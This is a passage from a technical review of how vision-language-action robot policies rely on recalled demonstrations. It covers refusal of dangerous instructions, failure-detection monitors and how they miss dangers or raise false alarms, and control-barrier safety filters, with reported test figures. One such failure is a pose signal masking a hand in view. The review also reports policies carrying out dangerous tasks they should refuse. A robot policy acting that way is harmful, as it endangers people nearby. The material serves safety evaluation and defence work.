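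Holding back the hardest level is a good way to test generalization, but a policy could pass some of these tests by recall. A detour recorded around a box also clears a vase of the same width, and rewording an instruction doesn't change which movement is safe. A tester would have to run the nearest recorded detour in each held-out scene to find out which tests require a new movement. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes simple replay less likely to work by adding obstacles that move during the episode, though a policy that recalls one chunk of actions at a time might still react to them.

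None of these studies compares a policy's avoidance movements with those in its demonstrations, so the claim that policies memorize safety behaviors is an inference from how they handle ordinary movements. The inference is reasonable because behavior cloning treats a detour or a stop like any other recorded action.

### Refusing a dangerous instruction

In *HAZARDARENA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies trained only on safe tasks would refuse dangerous ones. They built pairs of scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether the result is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 600 demonstrations of six safe tasks and compared early and late checkpoints. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous ones more often.

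The policies weren't trained on any demonstrations of refusal, so they had none to recall. The experiment therefore tested whether what the underlying vision-language model had learned about hazards was enough to stop the robot, and often it wasn't. A policy could complete the dangerous task by copying the safe movement, but one that had learned the skill more generally could have completed it too, so better generalization of movement doesn't necessarily make a robot safer.

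A clumsy policy can look safe because it drops the power bank, but a robot that fails when harm is already imminent hasn't refused the task. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore also record whether the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object and whether it reaches a point where the harm is imminent.

If a policy had been trained on refusals, a tester could check for memorization by rewording harmless instructions to make them dangerous and dangerous ones to make them harmless. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) makes harmless LIBERO instructions dangerous with small changes, such as specifying that a container going on the stove holds something flammable. A policy that recalls refusals of particular sentences may miss the new danger. For the reverse test, the tester could instruct the policy to move the flammable container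 away from the stove, which a policy that reacts only to the word "flammable" would wrongly refuse.

The pair matters because policies can miss even a plain prohibition, as π0.5 did in Grant and colleagues' experiment.

### Smooth movements on unfamiliar inputs

A person watching the robot may get no warning that recall is about to fail, because denoising tends to produce a practiced movement whether or not the observation resembles a recording. A policy can make a clean default movement when its camera image is nonsense, or a clean grasp at an object that isn't there. An observer therefore can't tell from a smooth movement whether the policy has recognized a hand.

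A monitor that samples several actions for the same observation and stops the robot if they differ may not help either. In Chew Chia and colleagues' artificial task, the policy trained on one action per observation hardly varied its actions even where they were often wrong, so such a monitor would usually not have stopped the robot. A more reliable monitor needs other information, such as the distance to the recordings or the position of the target.

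### The lookup table's alarm

The Action Lookup Table (ALT) from He and colleagues bases its warning on the cosine similarity between the encoded observation and the closest stored frame, which is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction. If the similarity is below a threshold γ, the robot switches to a safe fallback instead of executing the retrieved chunk.

He and colleagues tried the alarm on one ordinary scene and seven disturbed ones, with the cup always at a trained position:

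| Version of ALT | Disturbed scenes flagged |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, images only | All seven |
| γ = 0.9, images and gripper pose | Scenes 2 to 6 |
| γ = 0.75, images only | Scenes 6 and 7 |

None of the versions flagged the ordinary scene. With images only and γ = 0.75, ALT retrieved the correct demonstration in scenes 1 to 5. Changing the threshold doesn't change which stored frame is closest, so with the same encoder, at least five of the seven alarms at γ = 0.9 were false, in the sense that the retrieved movement would have worked.

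Adding the gripper's pose removed the alarm for scene 7, which both image-only versions had flagged. The retrieved demonstration was correct there, so the missing alarm did no harm. But the same effect could be dangerous if a person reaches into the scene. The person's hand would change the image but not the gripper's pose, so a familiar pose could keep the similarity above the threshold and prevent an alarm.

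The test doesn't measure missed alarms of this kind, because the scenes contained no hand and the cup never moved. A hand may also take up so little of the image that it barely changes the encoding. He and colleagues report that the threshold needed careful tuning, and seven scenes are too few to tune it for safety.

Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a robot often. If a monitor checks twice a second and wrongly stops the robot in 1% of checks, it stops the robot every 50 seconds on average. Limiting false stops to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate below 0.002%. Making the monitor less sensitive to reach that rate will probably also make it miss more real dangers.

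### An arm that stands still in the wrong place

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, use the target's position instead. They call it a memory trap when a VLA repeats a familiar movement although the scene has changed. Their detector raises an alarm when two conditions hold at once:

‖pₜ − pₜ₋Δ‖ < ε₁ and ‖pₜ − c‖ > ε₂

Here pₜ is the gripper's position now, pₜ₋Δ is its position a short time ago, and c is the center of the target. The system raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved and is still far from the target. The second condition prevents alarms during a careful grasp. To locate the target, the system uses a language model to name it, a segmentation model to find it in the image and a depth camera to place it in space.

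After an alarm, the robot returns to a better recent position. The system then has the VLA propose movements from several points nearer the target and selects the one that best approaches it while avoiding obstacles. The table shows successes in 20 trials on a real arm:

| Target moved by | π0 | π0 with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Not moved | 17 | 20 |
| 10 cm along x | 3 | 8 |
| 15 cm along x | 1 | 3 |
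| 10 cm along y | 4 | 10 |
| 15 cm along y | 0 | 2 |
| 10 cm along both | 6 | 13 |

These figures measure the whole system, not the detector's accuracy. In one comparison, intervening when the detector fired led to 13 successes, while always intervening at step 30 led to 12. That difference is too small to show that the detector's timing helps. Returning to an earlier position seems to matter more, since leaving it out led to only 8 successes.

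A more basic limitation of the detector as a safety device is that it fires only after the arm has made the wrong movement and come to rest, by which time the arm may already have hit someone. It could also fire when the robot has correctly stopped for a person's hand, because the robot is then still and far from its target, which meets both conditions. The intervention might then start the robot moving again, although its obstacle avoidance could keep the robot away from the hand if the camera sees the hand. Xu and colleagues designed the detector to rescue failing tasks, and anyone using it near people would need a separate signal for deliberate stops.

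### Detectors that learn

A detector can also be a trained network that predicts failure from camera images or the policy's internal activity, and such a network can memorize too. If all the failures in its training data were missed grasps, high accuracy on new missed grasps is little evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar hand. Wilkinson and colleagues raise a related concern that learned safety filters are only as reliable as the learned models they depend on.

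Accuracy is also misleading when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of movements are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 movements, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and misses two dangerous movements. Only 27% of its alarms are correct. Its accuracy is nearly 95%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

A general vision-language model can judge a robot's actions without training on that robot's failures. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested one along with fixed rules, such as keeping liquids away from electrical devices. They report that these checks greatly reduced unsafe behavior and had little effect on safe tasks.

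### Checking the movement against the scene

Instead of predicting failure, a safety filter can correct each command just before the robot executes it. Hu and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues both use control barrier functions for this. The filter defines a function h that is positive in free space and zero at the surface of an obstacle. It then finds the command u closest to the policy's command u₀:

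minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For example, let h be the distance to a stationary hand and α be 2 per second. The arm may then approach at up to 40 cm per second when it is 20 cm away, and at up to 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm away. These limits are the same whether the policy's movement was memorized or newly computed.

In the repeated SafeLIBERO test, both filters helped considerably:

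| Controller | Task completed | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| With the filter from Hu and colleagues | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| With the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

The filter from Hu and colleagues protects only the gripper, while the one from Wilkinson and colleagues covers the whole arm and any object it is holding. In simulation, both filters had better information than real sensors would provide. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran theirs on a real arm, 150 times a second, so it could correct a movement in the middle of a chunk. In a single continuous trial, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while keeping clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace. The filter can't handle obstacles that move too fast for its sensors or for the arm.

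A filter can make a policy that relies on familiar movements safer, but it doesn't give the policy new ones, so the policy can get stuck. Hu and colleagues found that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher than in most of its training data, and the policy then failed to resume the task. On SafeLIBERO's Object suite, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised collision-free success from 20.8% to 38.2% but lowered overall success from 49.5% to 39.0%.

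### The case for recorded movements

In a fixed workcell, restricting a robot to recorded movements can be an advantage. An explicit lookup table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can check the speed and path of every stored movement before the robot runs. If a movement causes a problem, they can find the recording it came from and delete that recording. He et al. also argue that a lookup table makes the robot's fallback behavior more predictable.

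The inspection has to cover how the robot combines the movements. A chunk that moves the arm 20 cm forward may be safe from its recorded starting point but hit a wall from another. To deal with this, engineers can allow a chunk to run only when the arm is near the posture where the recording began, and they can limit the jump between chunks. They also need a separate way to detect people, because someone may now be in a path that was clear during recording.

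This argument doesn't apply to a neural network that only tends to recall its demonstrations. He and colleagues' diffusion policy usually stayed close to its demonstrations, but nothing restricted it to them. Engineers can't list the policy's possible movements or tell from the demonstrations what it will do between them, so they couldn't guarantee its behavior even if it copied them 99% of the time.

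### What a safety claim should report

Anyone who claims that a robot stops for people should report how far the tests were from the demonstrations of stopping, measured by things that affect the correct response, such as the position, direction and speed of a person's hand. Pixel differences are a poor substitute, for the same reason as in ordinary tasks. For refusals, they should report the training instruction most similar to the test instruction and whether the difference in wording changes the correct response.

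For example, a developer might report that the robot stopped in 50 of 50 trials with the hand within 5 cm of a demonstrated position, but in 38 of 50 trials with the hand 20 cm away. Combining the two groups into 88 of 100 would hide the drop. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups would be 93–100% and 63–86%, so even the perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of 7%, which may be far too high for a robot working beside people.

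The developer should also report whether the nearest recorded movement would have been safe in each trial, because otherwise readers can't rule out recall as the explanation for the successes. If a filter or monitor was running, results with and without it would show how much of the safety came from the policy. The report should also include missed dangers and false alarms at each distance.

An outsider can't calculate these distances without information about the training data. Even the developer may not be able to rule out a similar episode in a very large collection, as Ai and colleagues found when they searched π0.7's data for air fryers. In that case, the report should give the distance as unknown and should not describe the test as new to the robot.
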